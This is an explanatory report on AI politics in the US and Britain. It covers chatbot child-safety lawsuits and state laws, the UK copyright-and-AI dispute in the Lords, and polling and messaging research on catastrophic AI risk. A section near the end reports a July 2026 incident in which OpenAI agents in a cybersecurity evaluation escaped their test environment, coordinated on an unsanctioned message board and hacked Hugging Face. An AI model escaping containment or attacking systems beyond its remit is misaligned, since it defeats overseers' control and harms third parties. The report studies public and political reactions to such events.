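Families took their grievances over chatbots to the courts as well as to legislators. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, declining at that stage to treat the output as protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the startup's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

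Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. A month later, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. OpenAI introduced parental controls that month, and Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for under-18s in November, before any court had found either company liable.

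These families' experiences were extreme, but many other parents were familiar with the products. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the charity Common Sense Media, found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly. About a third found talking to them at least as satisfying as talking to real friends.

State attorneys general can act on such worries without waiting for a legislature. Most are elected, many hope for higher office, and consumer protection laws let them investigate and sue companies. In August 2025, after Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, 44 attorneys general from both parties warned AI companies that they would be held accountable for harm to children. Kentucky's Republican attorney general sued Character.AI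 in January 2026. Paxton, as attorney general of Texas, had investigated both Character.AI and Meta over their chatbots. A year later, his Senate campaign was broadcasting deepfakes against his opponents. He could do both with little fear of losing Republican support.

New York was the first state to regulate companion chatbots, with rules that took effect in November 2025. California's followed in January 2026. California requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if users might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal intent. For users they know to be minors, operators must also give reminders every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to block sexual content. Families can sue over violations. Legislators in many other states introduced chatbot bills in 2026, and federal proposals to override state AI laws have often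 made an exception for child safety.

The consensus weakened when a bill would have cost companies more. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's chatbot law and vetoed a stricter bill on the same day. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them in certain ways. The technology industry had lobbied hard against it, and Newsom said it might amount to a complete ban for minors. Two weeks later, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a national ban on AI companions for minors, which would also have required chatbot companies to verify their users' ages. Nearly everyone agrees that chatbots should not harm children, but politicians disagree about whether children should be allowed to use them.

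Britain's Online Safety Act predated most of these products, and it left out some chatbots that only talk to one user at a time. In February 2026 the government said it would close that gap by making all chatbot providers protect users from illegal content.

### Do these laws help with wider AI safety?

A frontier safety law depends on people who can test a model, companies that must report what they find, and officials able to judge the results. The laws on deepfakes and chatbots create only some of this:

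| Measure | Who has to act | Main duty | Testing or reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Sites that host users' posts | Remove images within 48 hours | None by model developers |
| State laws on election deepfakes | Mostly campaigns | Label or withhold fakes | None |
| California chatbot law | Companion chatbot operators | Respond to suicidal users and protect minors | Annual reports from July 2027 |
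| British testing proposal, November 2025 | Nobody; approved testers may act | Check whether models can make child abuse images | Testing allowed, with no duty to test |

The Take It Down Act may be the most helpful measure for victims, but it contributes the least to wider AI safety. It deals with images after someone has published them and places no duty on the company whose model made them. Enforcing it doesn't require officials to learn how to examine a model.

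California's chatbot law goes a little further. It will require operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they follow. Officials will get practice collecting safety information from AI companies, but they will learn little from referral counts about what a model can do.

The British proposal is the closest to frontier testing. Making an image of child abuse is a crime even when the purpose is to test a model, so developers risked prosecution if they checked whether their own systems would produce one. In November 2025 the government proposed to let approved developers and child protection organisations run these checks. Testers would need access to models, legal protection and staff skilled at getting round safeguards, all of which would also help in testing whether a model assists with a biological weapon.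 The child protection charity NSPCC objected that testing should be compulsory. The skills carry over only partly to frontier testing, because testers looking for abuse images know what a failure looks like, whereas a model that hides its abilities or resists human control may give no obvious sign.

Lawsuits could do more than any of these laws to make companies test their models. The Raines alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into one week to release a model before Google did. A court that hears such a claim has to ask what tests a careful developer would have run, and lawyers can demand the company's internal records. In a nonbinding letter in December 2025, dozens of attorneys general asked 13 AI companies to let independent auditors examine their models for delusional or excessively flattering answers, and to set up procedures for reporting incidents. These requests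 closely resemble the duties in frontier safety laws. Settlements can end lawsuits before a court decides what counts as adequate testing, which limits what others can learn from them.

Popular laws on children and deepfakes could also reduce the pressure on legislators to pass more difficult AI laws. There is little sign of this in the first two states to act. California enacted a frontier safety law two weeks before its chatbot law, and New York's governor signed one in December 2025, a month after the state's chatbot rules took effect. But both states have Democratic legislatures and large technology industries, so they may have been unusually willing to pass both kinds of law. Researchers could learn more from states that regulated chatbots first and then had to decide whether to regulate the most capable models.

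## Copyright

Few of the Britons YouGov interviewed about AI mentioned creative work. Yet in 2025, with a general election up to four years away, musicians, authors and newspapers angry about the issue held up a government bill for a month and pushed ministers to drop their preferred policy.

Creators and AI developers disagree over whether developers may copy books, songs, pictures and articles to train models without permission or payment. Developers argue that a model learns patterns from these works, much as a reader does. Creators reply that no reader copies billions of works and then produces cheap substitutes for them. British law lets researchers copy works for non-commercial data analysis, but a company that trains a commercial model in Britain generally needs a licence.

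### The opt-out and the campaign against it

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the four options on which Keir Starmer's government consulted the public in December 2024. The government could leave copyright law alone, require licences in all cases, let developers copy works freely for training, or let them copy any work whose owner had not opted out. Ministers said they preferred the opt-out, along with rules on disclosure.

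An opt-out is hard for creators to use. A photographer can tell web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) to stay off her own website, but not off other sites that have reposted her pictures. Some developers disliked the plan too, because they thought it was stricter than other countries' rules. LexBlog mentions a further worry that the exception would be useless because so many owners would opt out.

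On 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, newspapers across the country carried the slogan "Make It Fair" on their front pages, and more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios. In May, over 400 creators, including Paul McCartney, Dua Lipa and Tom Stoppard, wrote to Starmer, as did the editors of almost all the national newspapers. According to a speech in Parallel Parliament's *Commons Amendments* (2025), he passed the letter to the department responsible for the policy they wanted him to overrule.

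The consultation drew 11,520 responses, many based on template letters. Ministers reported in December 2025 that 88% of those who used the online form wanted licences to be required in all cases, while 3%, or about 300 people, backed the government's preferred option. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures are better evidence of how well creators had organised than of what the public thought.

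### Five defeats in the House of Lords

Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, proposed amending the Data (Use and Access) Bill to require AI developers to disclose which works they had used, since authors cannot sue or charge for copying they don't know about. The bill dealt with matters such as digital identity and data protection. Chris Bryant, the minister in charge of it in the Commons, said in a debate quoted by Wiggin that it was "never intended to be about" AI and copyright.

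The government lost five votes on the subject, which UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) records:

| Date in 2025 | What Kidron's side asked for | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | A package on copyright compliance and disclosure | 145 | 126 |
| 12 May | Regulations on disclosure of the data used in AI models | 272 | 125 |
| 19 May | Draft regulations within six months of a government report on copyright | 289 | 118 |
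| 2 June | A ministerial statement and a draft bill | 242 | 116 |
| 4 June | The same statement and draft bill | 221 | 116 |

By June, Kidron was asking only for a promise of legislation. The Commons, where Labour had a huge majority, rejected every version.

A British bill passes between the two Houses until they agree on the text, a process known as ping-pong, and it can fall if both insist on their positions. The Commons can override the Lords after a delay, but only on bills that began in the Commons, and this one began in the Lords. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), the government's minister warned peers that they might lose the bill's help for bereaved parents, open banking schemes and new offences for intimate deepfakes. Ministers later brought one of those offences into force against users of Grok.

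Kidron had therefore, in effect, bundled a demand that few voters had noticed into a bill that the government badly wanted. She denied trying to wreck the bill. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), she pointed out that the measures for bereaved parents came from her own earlier campaign and promised to accept whatever the Commons decided next.

Opposition parties' desire to defeat the government does not fully explain the votes. On 19 May, 123 Conservatives, 67 independent crossbenchers, 58 Liberal Democrats and 18 Labour peers voted against the government, according to UK Parliament. Without the Conservative votes, the government would still have lost by 166 to 118.

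The Lords debated the bill for nearly 44 hours, more than a fifth of them during ping-pong, the exchange of amendments between the two Houses. They gave way on 11 June, and the Act put no new duty on developers. In return, ministers had to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI within nine months, with a progress statement after six (Hogan Lovells, 2025).

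### Where British policy stands

The campaign's main success came after it had lost in Parliament. According to Advanced Television's *UK begins AI copyright backdown* (2026), Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said "We have listened" on 18 March 2026 and announced that the government no longer had a preferred option. The government reported that most respondents had rejected the opt-out, that evidence on the economic effects was thin, and that ministers would not change copyright law until they were confident that reform would work. LexBlog noted that ministers had not clearly ruled out the opt-out.

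Little has happened since. Andy Burnham's government disbanded the science and technology department in July (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). In October, Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative MP who chairs the culture committee, complained that it was unclear which minister was responsible for copyright and AI (House of Commons, 2026, *AI and copyright*). She also asked when ministers would begin a consultation on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's face or voice), which they had planned for the summer.

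At the start of December 2026, the law on training is therefore much the same as before the consultation. Developers have no statutory duty to disclose the works they use, although the government said in its August reply to Phelan in *Protect creators' rights* that it was still considering one.

Creators have kept lobbying the government. Barbara Keeley, one of the 18 Labour rebels, appealed to the new prime minister in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (2026). The trade body UK Music was still lobbying in November, according to Auburn's *UK Music Urges Government Action on AI, Brexit and Funding* (2026). On 30 November, Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government to take* (2026) reported an open letter from the actors' union Equity calling for "personality rights" against unauthorised deepfakes. These rights may be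 easier to win than copyright protections because anyone can imagine having their face copied, while few people have a book or song to protect.

### Why a small group can beat a large one

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot to lose tends to organise better than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a copyright exception for AI training costs 100,000 authors £1,000 each and saves 50 million people £4 each on AI services. The country gains £100 million overall, but hardly anyone would write to an MP over £4.

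Olson saw that the authors have a problem too. Someone has a financial reason to campaign only if

p × b > c

where b is what she would gain from winning, p is how much her own effort raises the chance of winning, and c is what the effort costs her. If an author's letter raises the chance by one in a thousand, it is worth £1 to her, so she may leave the letter-writing to others. For a publisher with £20 million at stake, the same increase is worth £20,000, enough to pay a lobbyist for a while.

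Britain has about 2.4 million creative workers, a large group by Olson's standards. Their campaign succeeded partly because it included record companies, newspaper groups and stars with a great deal to lose, and partly because unions and collecting societies had already organised the rest. In the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society's *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), Dinenage said she had heard deep concern from creators well beyond the famous names. But Phelan's petition for a disclosure duty had just over 10,000 signatures when the government replied, equivalent to fewer than one in 200 creative workers.

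Unlike most interest groups, newspapers also had the power to report on a dispute in which they had a financial interest. Bryant complained in a debate published by Parallel Parliament that the Guardian had described the bill as one that "proposes allowing tech companies to use copyrighted material". The bill did not propose this, and Westminster Brief records that Bryant had already told MPs it would not change a single word of copyright law.

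Olson's theory is harder to apply to the technology companies. They are fewer and richer than the creators, so by his reasoning they should have organised even better. They did have access to Starmer. Kidron complained that he had entertained technology executives at his country residence and in Downing Street within days of the final debate. The political scientist James Q. Wilson used the term "interest group politics" for disputes in which both sides have concentrated interests. Olson's argument about small and large groups gives no way to predict who wins such disputes.

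The companies may have lost partly because they had less at stake in Britain than their size suggests. A developer that dislikes British copyright law can train its model in another country. Getty Images, which accused Stability AI of copying its photographs, dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. Getty lost most of the rest of the case in the High Court in 2025 and appealed in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Pinsent Masons' *The UK AI policy pivot signalled by new copyright reports* (2026) describes a matching change in government policy, from encouraging companies to train models in Britain towards using models trained elsewhere.

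The companies also had no strong reason to fight for an opt-out that some of them disliked. Most importantly, creators were defending existing law, so they could win by stopping the government from acting. They had done so before, when a Conservative government proposed a broad exception in 2022 and dropped it the following year. But they lost when they wanted Parliament to impose a new duty to disclose.

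Voters had very little to do with this. Members of the Lords are not elected, and the elected Commons sided with the government each time. Labour MPs may have thought creators had a good case without expecting to lose their seats over it.

### Polls paid for by one side

People usually side with creators in polls about copyright and AI, but interest groups have paid for many of those polls. When Whitestone Insight surveyed more than 2,000 British adults for UK Music, about 80% agreed that the law should stop developers from training AI on an artist's music without the artist's knowledge or permission, and 77% agreed that an AI-generated song amounts to theft if it doesn't acknowledge the creators of the original music.

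The wording of both statements encourages agreement. "Without their knowledge or permission" makes the practice sound underhand, and calling it "theft" presumes it is wrong. Neither statement mentions a possible drawback, such as more expensive AI services or companies moving abroad. A technology company could probably get a friendlier answer by asking whether AI should be allowed to learn from information that anyone can read online.

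The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, commissioned a US poll in 2024. About 60% of respondents opposed letting companies train AI on public data freely, and roughly three-quarters wanted companies to pay the people who created the data. Payment may have been more popular than a ban because it sounds like a compromise. The question also did not specify who would set the price or whether individual writers or large publishers would receive most of the money.

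Politicians give similar answers. In a YouGov poll of MPs commissioned by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society in early 2025, about nine in ten said that companies should declare the data they train on. Within months, the Commons repeatedly voted down amendments requiring this. An MP can support the principle and still follow the party whip, especially if the minister promises a better law later.

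None of these polls asked about votes. A better poll would describe the likely costs of compulsory licensing to a random half of the sample, then ask everyone whether the issue would change their vote. The share who say yes would probably be low, because so few people raised creative work unprompted in YouGov's interviews.

### American courts and settlements

American creators have mostly taken their grievance to court. The central question is whether training AI models on their work counts as fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Judges consider, among other things, what the copier used the work for and whether the copying damages the market for the original. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and authors, artists and record companies have brought dozens of other cases.

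In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The authors won far more money than the British campaign has, but the settlement compensated them for piracy. Under the same ruling, a developer that bought and scanned every book could have paid them nothing beyond the cover price.

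Two days after Alsup's decision, another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case but said that training on protected works without permission would often be unlawful. He thought that AI could flood the market with competing works, but that the authors suing Meta had failed to present evidence of this. This uncertainty gives both sides a reason to settle, and several record companies have ended lawsuits by licensing their music to AI companies.

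American creators could turn to the courts, so they had less need to win over legislators, but the dispute still reached Congress. In April 2024 Adam Schiff, a Democrat then running for the Senate in California, introduced a House bill to make developers disclose the copyrighted works they used. Hollywood's unions supported it. Schiff was already heavily favoured to win, so the race is weak evidence of whether the issue moved votes. In July 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed letting creators sue over unauthorised training. That month, Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model learned from.

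Creators had more influence in a fight over state laws. In mid-2025 Republican leaders tried to stop states from enforcing many of their own AI rules. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise she had helped negotiate, partly because she feared it would weaken protection for musicians. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of performers' voices, and music is one of Nashville's main industries. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. The musicians' complaint was only one of Blackburn's reasons, since she also worried about children, but it helped preserve state laws on many other AI risks.

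### Did copyright delay Britain's AI safety law?

Britain provides direct evidence of a link. The Guardian reported in June 2025, days after the fifth defeat, that ministers had delayed AI legislation by at least a year because they now planned one large bill covering both safety and copyright. Labour originally intended a short bill requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them for testing.

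Combining copyright and safety in one bill could have given the safety measures organised supporters they otherwise lacked, including creators' unions, newspapers and sympathetic peers. But the bill would have had to wait for the copyright consultation, and technology companies willing to accept testing might have opposed it over its licensing rules. Disclosure of training data would help authors claim payment, but officials would still need other evidence to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

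The Guardian reported that, besides copyright, ministers had two other reasons for delaying the earlier, narrower bill. They wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration, and they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. After the government decided in March 2026 not to change copyright law yet, it could have returned to the narrower bill, but the King's Speech in May contained no AI bill, as Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*.

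By October, ministers were treating AI safety separately from copyright. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, AI minister Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the government might strengthen a cyber security bill to cover AI incidents and the risk of losing control of AI systems. Narayan did not mention copyright. The bill was then in the House of Lords, where peers could try to add a disclosure duty, as they had with the data bill.

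## Catastrophic risk

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When Gallup asked Americans that autumn to name the country's most important problem, 1% named anything related to computers or technology. Most grievances about AI look smaller when people have to name a problem themselves, but concern about human survival nearly disappears.

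### Concerned, likely or almost certain

Other pollsters asked Americans similar questions in 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In March, YouGov asked about technology in general, without naming AI.

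| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35% |
| Politico, September | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| The Argument, May–June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Likely 27% |
| YouGov, March | Concern that a technology will end the human race | Very 14%, somewhat 26% |

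These results are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at only 2% can still reasonably be very concerned, because the loss would be total. YouGov's question also left people to think of AI for themselves, so the difference between its figure and Quinnipiac's does not mean concern nearly doubled in six months.

The 17% who called destruction almost certain are harder to take literally. Politico's poll was about AI "eventually" destroying humanity, so some may have been thinking of the distant future. Others probably chose the strongest answer to show how much they dislike AI.

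People who fear for human survival may worry more about human misuse of AI than about AI escaping human control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A candidate who talks only about rogue AI therefore leaves out the more common fear, although CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans also worry about models harming people on their own.

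The public is also wary of building much more capable systems. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of the respondents, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. These figures do not show that the issue could affect votes, as the headline suggests, because a voter who opposes superintelligence may never encounter a candidate who mentions it.

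### What people raise themselves

Britain has the better evidence on unprompted answers. During the week of the government's 2023 AI safety summit, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that when AI came up, 18% of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival, while half thought first of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society.

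For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked roughly 1,500 British adults in the summer of 2024 to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It estimated that 9% of the population would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics.

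In YouGov's chatbot interviews of April 2026, the share who raised catastrophe was much higher, at over a quarter, partly because AI had advanced a great deal in two years and partly because the interviews were about AI from the start. People seem to think of catastrophe fairly readily when they are talking about AI. They seem to think of AI much less often when the subject is the end of the world or the state of the country, and the state of the country is what voters usually have in mind when they choose a member of Congress.

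The Argument's survey allows a closer look, because it asked the same people about extinction and about their priorities. 27% thought extinction from AI likely, and 25% of all voters thought so without putting AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both. Since 6% of all voters put AI in their top two, the other 4% came from people who did not think extinction likely. The rates are then:

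- Among voters who thought extinction likely, 2 ÷ 27, or about 7%, put AI in their top two issues.
- Among all other voters, 4 ÷ 73, or about 5%, did so.

The published percentages are rounded, so the first rate could be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, about nine in ten people who expected AI to kill everyone prioritized something else. Jain's title says they don't care, but some may think no politician can do anything about the risk, or may have agreed with an alarming statement without thinking about it much.

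### Why the fear stays in the background

One explanation is that nobody can point to a past AI catastrophe. Jain and a colleague argue that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. The answers to Rethink Priorities' survey fit this fairly well, since people have seen floods, pictures of Hiroshima and a pandemic. But natural disasters, which are always in the news, came up in only 10% of answers. A familiar example is evidently not enough if people doubt that the threat could kill everyone.

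How soon people expect a catastrophe may also matter. Rethink Priorities estimated from a 2023 American survey that 22% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within fifty years, but only 9% thought so within ten. However, Menon and Zhang's experiment with forecasts about jobs suggests that a campaign cannot make people act just by announcing a nearer date.

Another proposed reason is that the people issuing the warnings also sell the product, but distrust of them explains less than it first seems to. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. Yet when Politico asked about the warnings themselves, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of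 human extinction believed it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Most people who distrust the companies apparently do not conclude that the danger is invented.

Catastrophic risk may strengthen the case for regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June survey, found that voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The institute campaigns for such rules and chose the questions, but each question offered respondents a real alternative.

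The lack of a personal remedy seems to deserve more weight than distrust, though the evidence for it is indirect. A parent can take a chatbot away from a child and a resident can vote against a data centre, but nobody can protect a household from a catastrophe that kills everyone. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests further psychological barriers: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between an extinction story and their own lives. In The Argument's survey, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where workers have already seen the most automation.

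Political remedies exist, and in a Politico poll 48% of Americans said AI was good enough and companies should pause its development. But few voters have had a chance to vote for such a remedy. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier safety law who ran for Congress in 2026, was unusual in making the subject part of his campaign.

### Experiments on the message

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of this argument into two steps: such talk increases hype and investment, and these distract people from present harms. According to the paper, the first step is doubtful because the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk, and more investment might not make people neglect current problems.

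In three online experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Reading about catastrophic risks raised concern about them but did not lower concern about immediate harms, which worried people more throughout.

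That is good evidence that individuals don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two, but legislatures do have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, regulators' attention or the political agenda. If a committee uses its only AI hearing to discuss bioweapons, it can't use that hearing for biased hiring software, even if its members worry about both.

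*From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes a test of messages about AI with 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the highest potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, ran the test with the campaign agency Blue State and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks. None of the three has an obvious interest in showing that warnings of extinction fail.

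The size of the sample limits how finely such a test can rank messages. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups' answers, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average share of people who give the answer. If researchers split 1,063 people between two messages and about half agreed, the researchers could reliably detect only a gap of nine percentage points or more. Existential risk consistently ranks last, and that pattern is more convincing than any single comparison, although the demographic groups overlap. A young woman counts in both the young group and the female group, so agreement between those groups is not fully independent evidence.

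The research firm Engagious found that warnings of catastrophe might work better at the end of a story about AI than as the whole story. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened. The story that worked with all of them began with current problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then described an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and hacked another company, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are small and have no control group, so they cannot show how many votes such a story would change, or whether the part about catastrophe added anything to the first two parts.

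All of these studies measured what people said, and Battiston and colleagues' petitions showed how little of that may turn into action. A better test would send each person one of three letters asking them to write to their representative in support of the same bill on testing AI models. The case for the bill would rest on harm to children in one letter, catastrophe in another, and both in the third. If about 3% of people normally wrote, detecting a rise to 4% would take some 5,400 recipients per letter, which a well-funded campaign could afford.

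### What changed after July 2026

The incident in Engagious's story was real. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent AI evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The incident was the nearest thing yet to a precedent for the loss of control over AI that some people had warned about.

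Polls from before and after it do not show one clear shift:

| Measure, American adults | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| Technology is the most important problem (Gallup) | Under 0.5%, July 2026 | 1%, autumn 2026 |
| Concern about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
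| Concern about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |

Quinnipiac provides the best comparison because it used the same wording in polls only six months apart. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good hardly changed between them. It had risen 11 points in the year to March, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), so opinion changed more before the break-in than after it. But the question was about people's own daily lives, and someone could be shaken by the incident without expecting AI to do more harm than good in theirs.

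YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* addresses the subject more directly, but its figures cover more than three years. YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 adults in April 2023 and found that 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov found 43% that November. It recorded a rise between March and June 2025, a year before the break-in became public. The break-in may explain some of the later increase among liberals, but if it had simply frightened people, conservatives should have become more worried too.

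By mid-September Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called for slower development, while Trump dismissed warnings of extinction. Polls taken that month therefore measured reactions to the warnings and to Trump as well as to what the agents had done. A pollster who was already interviewing people when news of the break-in came out could separate these effects better by comparing answers from the days before and after.

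Ordinary people were more likely to feel the rise in AI-assisted hacking that autumn. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that such attacks had increased markedly since September. During the rise, still only 1% of respondents to Gallup's open-ended question named technology. A hacking victim can blame others, such as the hacker or the company that lost the data, and may never learn that AI was involved.

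### The example of Three Mile Island

The history of nuclear power suggests how long a bigger shock might affect public opinion. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and well over 100,000 people temporarily left their homes. A 1994 review of three decades of polls by the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap found that support for building more nuclear plants fell after the accident, partly recovered within months, and then declined again. By the early 1980s opponents outnumbered supporters, and this shift did not reverse for many years.

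Inflation and the hostages in Iran mattered more to most voters in the 1980 presidential election than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and Ronald Reagan, who supported nuclear power, won easily. State votes on nuclear power went both ways. In September 1980, Maine's voters refused to close the state's only nuclear plant. That November, Oregon's voters required a national waste site and a statewide vote before any new plant could be built. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acted faster than voters in either state, halting new operating licences for about a year and tightening its safety rules.

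An AI accident may be a poor substitute for campaigning. When the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, the United States already had a nuclear regulator that could withhold licences, an organised anti-nuclear movement, and plants that people could see from their homes. Utilities had also been cancelling orders for years because of rising costs, so the accident alone did not stop the industry from growing. By contrast, the Hugging Face break-in forced nobody to leave home, and no American agency licenses AI models. A worse AI accident might change opinion quickly, but legislators would still have to create a regulator and define its duties.

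Jain offers a more recent comparison, the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the national right to abortion. Earlier polls showed that this would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. The comparison supports the idea that an issue can suddenly matter much more to voters when a feared event happens. But voters already knew where each party stood on abortion, whereas half of Americans agree with neither party on AI.

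### Argue from catastrophe or join other campaigns?

Advocates of AI safety disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some openly base their case on catastrophic risk, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares did in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others would start with harms that people already feel, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposes.

One argument for campaigning openly about catastrophic risk is that different arguments are likely to produce different laws. Legislators can satisfy voters who want lower power bills or age checks on chatbots without finding out whether a model could help to build a weapon or resist being shut down, and they have no reason to write laws about those dangers if they never hear about them. The Zurich experiments suggest that raising these dangers would not reduce the public's concern about present harms.

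Openness also protects trust. A group that recruits people over their electricity bills and later asks them to support controls on superintelligence may look as if it has used them. Advocates can also persuade legislators without first moving voters. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a campaign by the group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful systems, although no general election was near. Their support had not produced a law a year later, so it is stronger evidence that legislators will consider the argument than that they will act on it.

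Campaigns about familiar harms have produced results, including local votes against data centres. In 2025, worries about children and musicians helped persuade the Senate to leave state AI laws alone, which also protected states' freedom to regulate catastrophic risks. Fear of extinction alone would probably have won over fewer Republicans like Marsha Blackburn. Unions, parents' groups and creators also bring members, money and experience that a new movement lacks.

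Campaigners can resolve part of the disagreement by separating the reason for a law from the law itself. In Quinnipiac's survey, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. People can want a powerful product tested before its release without believing that extinction is likely. A campaign could ask for testing in plain terms, give children's safety or hacking as the first reason, and openly give catastrophe as another. Engagious's groups liked an argument in roughly that order. This seems the most promising approach for a testing bill on the evidence so far, though nobody has yet tested its effect on real votes.

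Campaigning on job losses would work less well for advocates who want to halt advanced AI development altogether. Data centres and chips account for so much investment that a sudden stop could cause a recession. Workers who had joined the campaign because they feared losing their jobs to AI might then lose them in that recession, and would have good reason to change sides.

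## Campaign money and what the advertisements talked about

Campaign money can change how much an issue counts in an election without changing anyone's opinion of it. Donors can threaten to spend against any candidate who raises the issue, so that candidates keep quiet and voters get no choice on it. Advertisers can also make a race about another subject. If a month of commercials leads Carol to give immigration more weight, she gives prices and AI less, even though her views on all three haven't changed. Sometimes the spending itself becomes a campaign issue, because opponents tell voters who paid for the ads.

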